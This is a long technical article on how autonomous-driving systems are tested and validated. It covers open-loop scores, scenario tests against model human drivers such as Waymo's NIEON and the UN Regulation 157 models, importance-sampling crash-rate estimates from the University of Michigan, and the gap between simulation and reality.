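Even the best of these scores can't be read as crash rates. A collision score of 98.5 means the car caused a collision in at least one of every 67 four-second plans, or about once every four and a half minutes of planned driving. Waymo's cars are in about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, regardless of fault. The test scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, and the collisions milder than injury crashes, but a test with a few thousand scenes can't distinguish a system with Waymo's record from one that crashes a hundred times as often.

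*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as supplementary measures. This includes scores from a newer Waymo test that compares plans with human raters' preferences. Guan and colleagues want researchers to report at least one test on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts to the vehicle. Neither kind of test establishes how a model would perform on the road. The correlation studies discussed here also don't compare scores with crashes on public streets.

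### What more data and computing power buy

Some of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results arises because researchers compare models with different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues avoided this by training one design at many sizes, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Then they had each model drive 30-second scenarios in a simulator in which some of the traffic could react. As training computation C increased, open-loop errors fell, and so did the number of failed scenarios, roughly following

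failures = aCᵇ + K,

where b is negative and K is the number of failures that more computation would not remove. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the failures above K.

A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall because the car hesitated less, even if it caused just as many collisions. Waymo's *scaling laws in autonomous driving* (2025) extends the finding to real-world performance, but all the closed-loop tests took place in simulation.

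Other results are mixed. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop error fell steadily with more data, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving in the same way. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute earlier conflicts to differences between models, but that explanation fits this study less well because the study varied the amount of training data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simulated collisions fell with more data for most kinds of maneuver. Collisions while reversing disappeared after 5,000 training scenes, but this is weak evidence because reversing was so rare in the tests.

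Scaling curves also show average performance across a dataset. Waymo's dataset covers 5.6 million miles, so a situation that arises once every million miles would appear in it about six times. A model's average score could improve steadily even if the model learned almost nothing about that situation.

### When there is no intermediate output to score

When an end-to-end network outputs only a path, engineers have no boxes or forecasts to score. They also can't simulate a missed pedestrian by deleting one between perception and planning, although they can still corrupt the inputs, as in the test with VAD's cameras.

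One remedy is to have the network output objects and forecasts as well as a path, as Waymo does. But VAD had such outputs, and its path hardly changed when its detection score fell to zero. A good detection score from an end-to-end model is relevant to safety only if the planner uses the detections, so engineers also have to test whether it does.

Another remedy is probing. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* trains a simple linear model to predict the movements of surrounding vehicles from the driving network's internal activity, and looks for links between errors in those predictions and errors in the car's own plan. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a path, which is why the link to planning errors matters.

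Vision-language models process images and text together, and vision-language-action models also output driving actions, so they can describe a scene and explain a maneuver. Liao and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how to tie the models' reasoning to the traffic and to the chosen action. Until they do, a correct explanation is weak evidence of safe driving. A model might write that it is slowing for a cyclist but output a path on which the car doesn't slow down. Engineers can check for such mismatches and can also remove the cyclist from the image to see whether both the explanation and the path change.

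### From a crash target to a pass mark

There is no accepted method for turning a target for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum crash rate, into a pass mark for a neural network. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, requires a traceable link between the two but gives no specific method for making one. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identified the same gap in an earlier safety-case template. The template's examples included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, with no argument connecting them.

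Their own proposal is the most complete of those described here. Engineers start with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divide it among hazardous situations, such as turning left while an oncoming car is too close. For each situation, they work out which sequences of errors could cause a crash. They estimate how often the situation arises and how often such a sequence would end in a crash, then calculate how often the detector may produce such a sequence. They divide that allowance among conditions such as rain and darkness and convert it into permitted error rates for single frames.

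Suppose the target is at most one left-turn crash per 100 million miles caused by the detector missing an oncoming vehicle. Suppose also that the car has to wait for an oncoming vehicle before turning left once every 10 miles, or 10 million times over that distance. If half of the dangerous misses end in a crash, the detector can make a dangerous miss in at most 2 of those 10 million turns.

The pass mark for a single frame therefore depends on how misses cluster. Suppose the car turns into danger if the detector misses the oncoming vehicle in at least 6 of 20 frames. If misses are independent, the detector can miss the vehicle in about 1.3% of frames and still meet the target. If it misses the vehicle in either all 20 frames or none, the limit is 0.00002%, which is tens of thousands of times stricter. Without evidence about clustering, a pass mark such as "99% of frames" can't show whether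 the detector meets the target.

Confirming the stricter limit directly would take 15 million turns without a dangerous miss, or 150 million miles of driving. That is more than half of what Waymo had driven by June 2026, and it would cover only one type of error in one version of the detector. The calculation also assumes that every other component works as designed and that engineers have listed all the dangerous situations, which they can't be sure of on open roads.

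Error injection can supply some of the missing numbers, such as how many missed frames make the car turn and how often a crash follows. But the method needs a perception component whose output engineers can check. For a network that goes straight from images to a path, they can only set a crash limit for the whole turn, which in this example is the original target of one in 10 million. They then have to test the network against that target in driving, on the road or in simulation.

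## Set scenarios and comparison with a model human driver

In scenario-based testing, engineers put a complete driving system into a chosen situation, such as another car cutting in, and check how it responds. They have to decide which situations to include and which responses are good enough.

### From a description to a pass or fail

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Myers and Saigol (2020) explain in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in". A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a gap of 5 to 60 m. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

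Crash databases record which collisions happen but little about the seconds before impact. Recordings of ordinary driving and near-crashes supply realistic speeds and gaps. Experts add situations by working through the combinations of road users, maneuvers and road layouts possible within the ODD.

Ten parameters with five possible values each give nearly 10 million concrete scenarios, so engineers either pick representative values or use an algorithm to search for values at which the system fails. They run most scenarios in simulation and repeat some on a test track to check the simulator.

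Myers and Saigol score the runs by separating rules that a car must never break from outcomes that must not happen too often. A car must never cause a collision when everyone else is behaving reasonably, so the system fails after one such collision. When another driver behaves unreasonably, a single crash is weak evidence, so assessors have to estimate a crash rate. Suppose cut-ins happen once an hour, one in 100 is severe, and the ADS crashes in one in 1,000 of the severe ones. The ADS would then crash once per 100,000 hours, a rate that a regulator can compare with a limit.

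Under the international standard ISO 34502 (2022), developers identify what could make driving dangerous, derive critical scenarios from it and test the automated driving system in them. They can set the pass mark as a maximum rate of hazardous behavior or as the performance of a model human driver. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the city streets where most robotaxis drive.

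In the process set out by the European research project SUNRISE, assessors create scenarios, allocate them to suitable test methods, run and evaluate them, decide whether the system is acceptable, and keep monitoring it in service. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the coverage of a scenario set, meaning how well it spans the ODD, from the completeness of each description. A set might include every type of junction and still be of little use if the descriptions leave out vehicle speeds or lighting. Assessors can measure coverage only against some list or model of the ODD, so a figure of 95% would not account for situations missing from that list or model.

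### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Some crashes are unavoidable for any driver, so a test that allowed no collisions would fail every system. The UN's safety principle is that automated vehicles should not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) grades systems pass or fail only on events that are both. The system should reduce the harm from events that are foreseeable but unpreventable, and engineers should learn from preventable events that nobody foresaw.

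A reference driver model is a mathematical model of how an attentive human would respond, and it can determine which crashes count as preventable. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems on highways, provides two such models as guidance. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes both. One represents a "competent and careful" driver. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

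Suppose an automated car is traveling at 30 m/s (67 mph) and a car in the next lane cuts in at a steady 20 m/s. The gap between them closes at 10 m/s until the automated car brakes.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Gap used up (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Braking builds up, and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 | 3.9 |
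| Total | 2.8 | 21 |

The car only has to slow to the other car's speed, which takes less distance than the 103 m needed to stop completely from 30 m/s. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is more than 21 m when the other car leaves the center of its lane. By this standard, a crash after a cut-in at 25 m is preventable, but an ADS could crash after a cut-in at 18 m and still pass, because that crash counts as unpreventable.

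This boundary depends heavily on the response time. A driver who responded half a second sooner would need only 16 m and would avoid the crash at 18 m.

Olleja and colleagues found that real drivers responded sooner than the "competent and careful" driver model. They took 38 near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a study that had recorded thousands of Americans' everyday driving, and replaced each driver's braking with the model's. With no braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash. The human drivers avoided a crash in all 38, but the model crashed in three. When the model braked, it did so a median of 0.5 seconds later than the person had.

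Near-crashes are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash, so the comparison favors the human drivers. This bias probably explains little of the difference, because only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. The model's fixed delay is a better explanation. All three of the model's crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. At 1.5 m/s, a car moves 1.7 m sideways during the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes.

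Besides the model that is too lenient for cut-ins, the regulation includes the Fuzzy Safety Model, which can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. Its developers found in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that such anticipation greatly reduces the number of crashes that count as unpreventable. In the 38 near-crashes, the model had no collisions, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human drivers, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider it overly careful and warn that an ADS judged against it could fail because of a crash that no careful human could have prevented.

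### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). It represents a driver who, unlike any real person, is never drunk or drowsy and never looks away.

NIEON's response time varies with the situation. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes, real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment at which to start the clock. NIEON's clock starts when another road user first does something surprising, and the response time is

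response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign until the need to act is clear. Waymo fits a and b to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. If the car in front brakes abruptly, the modeled driver reacts quickly, while a danger that develops slowly gets a slower response, as Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains.

Once NIEON responds, it reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 m/s² in less than 0.3 seconds. In the cut-in example, this would reduce the gap needed from 21 m to 19 m with the same 1.15-second response time. NIEON can also swerve. The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result. A human driver must choose without knowing how each option will turn out, so NIEON is a demanding standard in this respect.

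### Replaying fatal crashes in Arizona

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Waymo's software and NIEON in reconstructions of real crashes. Waymo first released the study in 2022, and the 2026 version reports the same results.

Chandler, Arizona, had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing that Waymo would use the results. Waymo then replaced one of the original vehicles with its simulated car. It excluded heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where the road layout had changed, which left 72 crashes and 91 different roles for the simulated car.

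In 52 of those roles, it replaced the driver who had made the first surprising move, for example by running a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond.

| Outcome when the Waymo had to respond | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Avoided without emergency action | 20 |
| Avoided by hard braking or swerving | 12 |
| Not avoided, but less severe | 4 |
| Hit from behind, with no way to avoid it | 3 |

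Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON in the 16 cases that required emergency action. Waymo's software avoided 12 of these crashes (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). Waymo's software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's software is better than an attentive human. The injury estimates are somewhat more convincing. In all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, the Waymo had a lower estimated injury risk, mainly because it responded earlier. But in all six, another vehicle turned left across the car's path, so they show an advantage in only one kind of emergency.

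The perfect score in the 52 other roles is less impressive than it looks. A simulated car that obeys traffic signals won't repeat the mistake of a driver who ran a red light. And because humans caused all these crashes in Chandler, the set can't include failures peculiar to software, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. An example of such a failure is a software update that causes cars to drive past stopped school buses.

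### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger test program, in which Waymo uses NIEON as the pass mark. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the company tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user did something surprising. In 48% of them, the other road user was a pedestrian or cyclist.

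Engineers began with the scenarios they had used for Chandler, removed those that didn't apply, such as roundabouts, and looked for new situations to add. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more common in San Francisco, so they added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. Other new scenarios involved a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. Staff acted out many of the scenes on a test track, with mannequins where it was too dangerous to use people. The simulator then replayed the recorded sensor data, sometimes with the other road users' positions or speeds changed to make a collision more likely. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, engineers simulated the sensor data too.

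A scenario can't distinguish good driving from bad if every driver crashes in it or none does. The engineers therefore varied NIEON's response time and checked whether its collision rate changed significantly in each group of scenarios. They added more scenarios to any group where it didn't.

The scenarios were divided into 35 groups, each covering one type of conflict. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in each group at avoiding both collisions and crashes with a substantial risk of serious injury. "Substantial" meant an estimated chance of at least 5% for crashes between vehicles and at least 1.5% for child pedestrians. The ADS also had to match NIEON across all the vehicle scenarios combined and across all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Waymo gave NIEON a faster response in the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, which made the test harder.

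The software passed. But Waymo didn't publish the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily or narrowly.

Waymo checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. The simulation has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. When engineers ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

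In both studies, Waymo's employees chose the scenarios, built the model driver and ran the simulations. Outsiders would need the company's software and a comparable simulator to repeat the simulations. Independent researchers have tested other parts of the approach. Olleja and colleagues examined the UN's driver models. In a University of Michigan competency test, reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs.

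### Do the results match the road?

Waymo's road record now allows a rough check of the Arizona simulations. The simulated Waymo avoided the crash in 84 of 91 roles, or 92%. On the road, through June 2026, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. The overall percentages are close, but the results match less well for individual types of crash.

| Type of crash | Arizona simulations | Injury crashes on the road, compared with the human benchmark |
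|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Avoided none of the 3 in which the Waymo was hit from behind | 48% fewer |
| At an intersection | Avoided 5 of the 9 that required emergency action | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | Avoided all | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | Avoided all | 86% fewer |

The simulations correctly indicated that being hit from behind would remain a problem, since rear-end collisions show the smallest reduction on the road. The simulation and road results for pedestrians and cyclists also agree reasonably well.

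The other four crashes that the simulated Waymo failed to avoid were all at intersections, yet intersections are among the places where Waymo's road record is strongest. This is probably because the 5 out of 9 result covers only situations that had already become emergencies, in fatal crashes. The road record also reflects the emergencies that Waymo's cars prevented by stopping at red lights or slowing down early. Converting a score for emergency responses into a crash rate requires knowing how often the car gets into emergencies.

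Researchers can't check Waymo's larger program even this roughly, because the company doesn't weight its 13,000 scenarios by how often they occur and says they aren't meant to estimate a crash rate. The software passed in all 35 groups, so the published result doesn't show where the software was weakest. If Waymo released the software's margin over NIEON for each group, researchers could see whether the groups with the smallest margins later had the most crashes.

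The program also tests only responses to other people's surprising behavior. Waymo uses other methods, including hazard analysis and simulations based on large amounts of recorded driving, to find faults that could make its own cars cause a crash.

### Missing scenarios and familiar tests

The most obvious objection to scenario tests is that they may leave out a dangerous situation. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 cases from Waymo's road testing in which a safety driver took over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have collided while responding to another road user. The scenario library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers hadn't included.

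Waymo added scenarios for all 106 and regards this feedback from the road as an essential part of the method. The next review should find fewer gaps, but measuring how many remain would require a new sample of events. Checking a list of scenarios against crash databases, as the Japanese carmakers do with German, American and Japanese data, helps to cover human mistakes but does little to reveal situations that only software handles badly.

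Another concern is that Waymo uses its scenarios throughout development, so engineers can keep adjusting the software until it does well on them without making it equally good in similar situations they haven't tested. Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set because it lets them compare one release with the next. Such comparisons are difficult with algorithms that search for new failures, because they produce different scenarios each time. Waymo also uses other simulations to look for unknown failures. An outside laboratory could keep some scenarios secret and replace them after each release.

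Interpreting the results of a fixed test still requires judgment. In one release of Waymo's software, simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians increased because the car had begun to brake hard instead of passing close by. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious and, since the software still met the criteria, made no further changes. That may have been right, but the decision depended on the developer's own interpretation of a worse score.

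### Who sets the model driver's reflexes

A developer that chooses its own model driver can make the test easier by giving that driver a longer response time. Waymo sets the difficulty through *a*, the constant in NIEON's response time. Kusano and colleagues don't give the values they used, but they say the company makes its targets stricter over time. UN Regulation 157 lists its parameters, though Olleja and colleagues note that it includes no explanation of where they came from.

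Myers and Saigol also argue that a regulator using a reference driver has to show that the model is sound, and that a rule that an ADS must never do worse than the model in any scenario could lead developers to copy it. Waymo avoids the second problem by comparing totals for groups of scenarios, but the ADS could then do badly with wheelchair users, for example, and still pass if it did well with other pedestrians.

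These are good reasons to publish the parameters and test them against human driving, but not to give up on model drivers. The alternative is often a phrase such as "careful and competent", which each assessor interprets differently. Olleja and colleagues could not have shown that the UN model brakes too late if the regulation did not state exactly when it brakes.

### What happened before the emergency

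The most serious weakness of Waymo's comparison is that NIEON takes over at the speed and position the ADS has already chosen. Of the 32 Arizona crashes that the ADS avoided by responding, 20 never required emergency action because it had slowed early or otherwise driven well. The comparison with NIEON doesn't measure this benefit, and a system that drove less carefully wouldn't be penalized for it.

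Starting the model driver at the ADS's speed could even make careless driving look better. In the cut-in example, an ADS that approached 5 m/s faster would close the gap at 15 m/s. At that speed, the model driver would need 36 m to avoid a crash, instead of 21 m. A crash after a cut-in at 30 m would then count as unpreventable, although the model driver would have avoided it at the lower speed.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) make this criticism more broadly in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They argue that scenario tests focus on avoiding collisions and neglect the overall quality of driving.

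Scanlon and colleagues accept the limitation. They deliberately isolated emergency responses, and suggest building another reference model for the driving that comes before an emergency. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association opposes uniform tests of that earlier driving. It regards anticipating possible collisions, such as when cargo looks likely to fall from a truck ahead, as an area in which manufacturers should compete.

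That is a fair argument against prescribing one correct response to loose cargo. But a test could begin several seconds earlier, let both the ADS and the model driver choose their own speeds, and score only what happens when the cargo falls. Such a test of the Santa Monica collision would compare how fast each would drive past a line of cars outside a school and how quickly each would brake for the child.

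## Simulated traffic that estimates a crash rate before deployment

Engineers could estimate an ADS's crash rate before deployment by building a statistical model of ordinary traffic, letting the ADS drive through it and counting the crashes. This capability test would estimate an outcome, whereas Waymo's 13,000 scenarios aren't meant to estimate a crash rate. But a good driver crashes so rarely that nearly all of the simulated driving would be uneventful. Researchers therefore make dangerous maneuvers much more common than they are on the road, and correct the estimate for this afterwards.

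### Making danger common and correcting for it

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters on real roads, and engineers make this happen in one of every 10 encounters in the simulator. They run 1,000 encounters, and the ADS crashes in 20 of them, each time after a dangerous cut-in. Dangerous cut-ins are 10,000 times as frequent in the simulator as on real roads, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate on real roads is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2 per million encounters. At that rate, 20 crashes would take about 10 million ordinary encounters.

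Statisticians call this importance sampling. The general formula is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and I is 1 if a drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of that drive's traffic under ordinary conditions, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The weight W is P(x)/q(x), which is 1/10,000 for the crashes in the example.

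The correction works only if the altered traffic can still produce every situation in which the ADS might crash. The estimate can also be very noisy. One more crash, in an encounter without a cut-in, would have a weight of about 1.1 and raise the estimate from 2 to about 1,100 per million. A single crash is too little evidence to tell whether the ADS is that dangerous, although an ADS that crashes in ordinary traffic may well be.

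Longer drives make the estimate noisier because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every altered choice in it. If engineers alter 100 choices and each ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can range from less than 0.00003 to nearly 14,000, so a few drives can dominate the estimate. Engineers therefore try to alter the traffic only at moments that affect whether a crash happens.

### The curse of rarity

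In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous, which vehicle should do it and what maneuver it should make. Standard reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because almost none of the training data contained a crash or anything close to one.

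Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this happens because dangerous events are rare and each traffic situation has a huge number of variables. They consider the shape of the distribution, the "long tail" of unusual events that engineers often blame, inessential. A neural network learns by estimating from data how to adjust its parameters. Under simplifying assumptions, if, for example, one data point in a million is safety-critical, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the critical data. The problem gets worse as cars improve, since they have fewer failures to learn from.

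Feng and colleagues addressed this by discarding the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. They then tested a simulated driver on 400-meter stretches of a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, it crashed 0.158 times per million tests. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests, or about 47 million miles, during which the driver would crash about 30 times. With the trained traffic, the estimate took an average of 91,000 tests, or about 23,000 miles, which is 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in that traffic, but their unequal weights offset most of the gain.

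The researchers claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest come from a real car on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough, compared with the 25 million and 21 million that natural traffic would require. They must have calculated those larger numbers, since nobody could run that many tests on a track.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that they agree on average with those from the natural traffic model, though not necessarily with crash rates on real roads. The model also covers only moving vehicles and road layout, leaving out conditions such as weather.

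### The University of Michigan's two tests

The same research group then designed an assessment that outsiders could run without access to a developer's software. The group released a first version in May 2025 and a revised one in two parts in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system.

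The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driver's license exam. It covers 14 skills, and the corresponding crash types made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. For cut-ins, the researchers extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the ADS would have to brake at each combination of gap and speed. They dropped the trivial and impossible combinations and sampled most densely where the ADS would have to brake as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses.

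Each case was run three times, and a single collision meant that the software lacked the competency. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 competencies. It handled cut-ins, following another vehicle, a vehicle drifting over from a lane going the same way, people at crosswalks, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights.

| Competency that Autoware lacked | Runs that ended in a collision |
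|---|---|
| Responding to a person crossing outside a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into its lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 3% |

The researchers deliberately chose many hard cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates. The software could also pass a test without driving well. In 81% of the cut-in runs, Autoware reacted more cautiously than the researchers considered normal, which could lead to a rear-end collision on a real road.

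A pass in one case is evidence about untested cases only if software that handles one case will handle similar ones. Part I of the study assumes this, but over a narrower range for riskier cases. This is plausible for a simple braking rule but less so for a neural network.

The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Recorded driving includes too few crashes to show how people cause them, so the researchers gave each simulated driver some probability, at each moment, of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in real crash records.

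To make crashes more common, the simulator identifies a vehicle that could endanger the ADS. For each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the probability of each maneuver in normal driving by the chance that the maneuver would cause a crash, then adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, while the others drive normally. Because the researchers can't look inside the ADS, they estimate the chance of a crash with a model of human driving. The simulator therefore won't increase the frequency of situations where a software fault would cause a crash but a human driver would be in no danger.

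After about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who crash 3.00 times per million miles.

At that rate, Autoware would crash 30 times in about 10,000 miles of natural simulated traffic, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. It matters much more for a system that rarely crashes. The highway driver that Feng and colleagues tested crashed only about 0.6 times per million miles, but it was a simple driving model on a simple road. The Michigan result doesn't show that the method would be accurate for a complete urban ADS that is as safe as a human driver.

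Estimates can also vary greatly between studies. The 2023 track results imply that a car running Autoware at Mcity would crash about 1.4 times per million tests in natural traffic. If each test covered about a mile, that rate is about 2,000 times lower than the later estimate. The later study used newer versions of Autoware and the traffic simulator, so each estimate could be right for its own setup. Neither can be treated as a general crash rate for Autoware.

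The test also revealed faults in Autoware. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle that was edging in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a fixed scenario could easily miss. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in an intersection on a green light because its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account and predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red one.

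### A real car among virtual traffic

The researchers repeated the crash-rate test with a real Lincoln on the Mcity track. A computer copied the Lincoln's position into the simulation, where virtual vehicles reacted to it. The computer then sent the virtual vehicles' positions back to the car's software, so the Lincoln could collide with them without anyone getting hurt. In one collision, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The crashes over several laps were consistent with those in the simulation.

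This setup tested the Lincoln's real brakes, steering and delays, but not its perception, because the software received the exact position of every virtual vehicle. The researchers could have tested more of the system by inserting the virtual vehicles into the camera images instead.

The researchers also ran part of the competency test on a Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving, which had to detect objects with its own cameras. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but with so few tests, all at about 20 mph, the result mainly shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without the manufacturer's help.

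Autoware's results don't apply to commercial robotaxis. Autoware is widely used in research, but the Michigan researchers say it may not match systems like Waymo's. Over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, including trivial ones. A fleet with Autoware's estimated crash rate would have had about 150,000 over the same distance.

### Whether the simulation matches the road

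An ADS may pass in simulation and fail on the road if the simulator is easier than reality. Faults in the simulator also cause false alarms, which waste engineers' time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce differences between simulation and reality.

Of the 235 studies, 23 reported no metric and 16 had no substantive evaluation. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or perception. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: perception, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even reporting several kinds doesn't show that a difference in the images changes how the car drives, or that a change in driving alters the test result. More realistic images may make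 no difference, but a small timing error may determine whether the car brakes soon enough.

Perception is the clearest gap in the Michigan crash estimate. The simulation always gave Autoware the positions of other road users, so it could not fail to detect a wheelchair user or mistake a truck for open road. The estimate covers only crashes that result from Autoware's decisions and control.

Errors in the behavior of simulated drivers are harder to see. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins actually occur once in 50,000 encounters instead of once in 100,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't correct this mistake. The estimate also depends on how other drivers react to the ADS. A person who starts to cut in may notice the ADS and pull back, but in the Michigan competency test, a vehicle that has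 started to cut in keeps its speed and doesn't react.

The Michigan researchers checked their simulated traffic against real crash data. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021, and the types of crash were similar to those in Ann Arbor. The researchers had tuned the simulated errors to crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can also reproduce crashes between human drivers without reproducing how people behave around a robotaxi.

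Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and with a real vehicle, then reporting both the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in the real tests. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios both ways, and the car passes 93 in both, fails 2 in both, fails 4 only in the real tests and fails 1 only in simulation. The results agree in 95% of the scenarios, but the simulation misses four of the six real failures.

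Paired tests can also make an imperfect simulator useful. Sim2Val, which Lambertenghi and colleagues mention, does this with a statistical technique called control variates. Engineers measure something on the road, such as hard braking, and simulate the same drives. They then simulate many more drives and adjust the road result by the difference between the average for the matched simulations and the average for the larger set. If the simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, this can reduce the road driving needed for a given precision by about four fifths. A poor simulator makes the adjustment less helpful, but the estimate still relies on the road measurement. The technique is much harder to use for crashes, because few real drives include one.

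A more direct test would be to predict the crash rate of a new software release and compare it with the release's actual crash rate on the road. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo has about 34 injury crashes every three months, which is enough to check such a prediction to within about a third.

### World models as test environments

Many developers now want to test end-to-end networks, which need realistic camera images rather than a list of positions. A world model is a neural network that can generate such images. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulation that starts with a recording, to give the driving software time to process the scene. The software then chooses a path, the simulator moves the car along it, and the world model generates the next camera images. These go back to the driving software, and the cycle repeats.

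Each generated image influences the next, so small errors can accumulate until a lane bends or a car disappears. *HorizonDrive* (2026) shows examples in which roads and traffic remain coherent over long drives, but examples can't establish how often a model fails. *WorldLens* (2025) tests world models by having software drive in them until it finishes the route, hits something or leaves the road. After a crash, engineers still have to find out whether the driving software or the generated world caused it.

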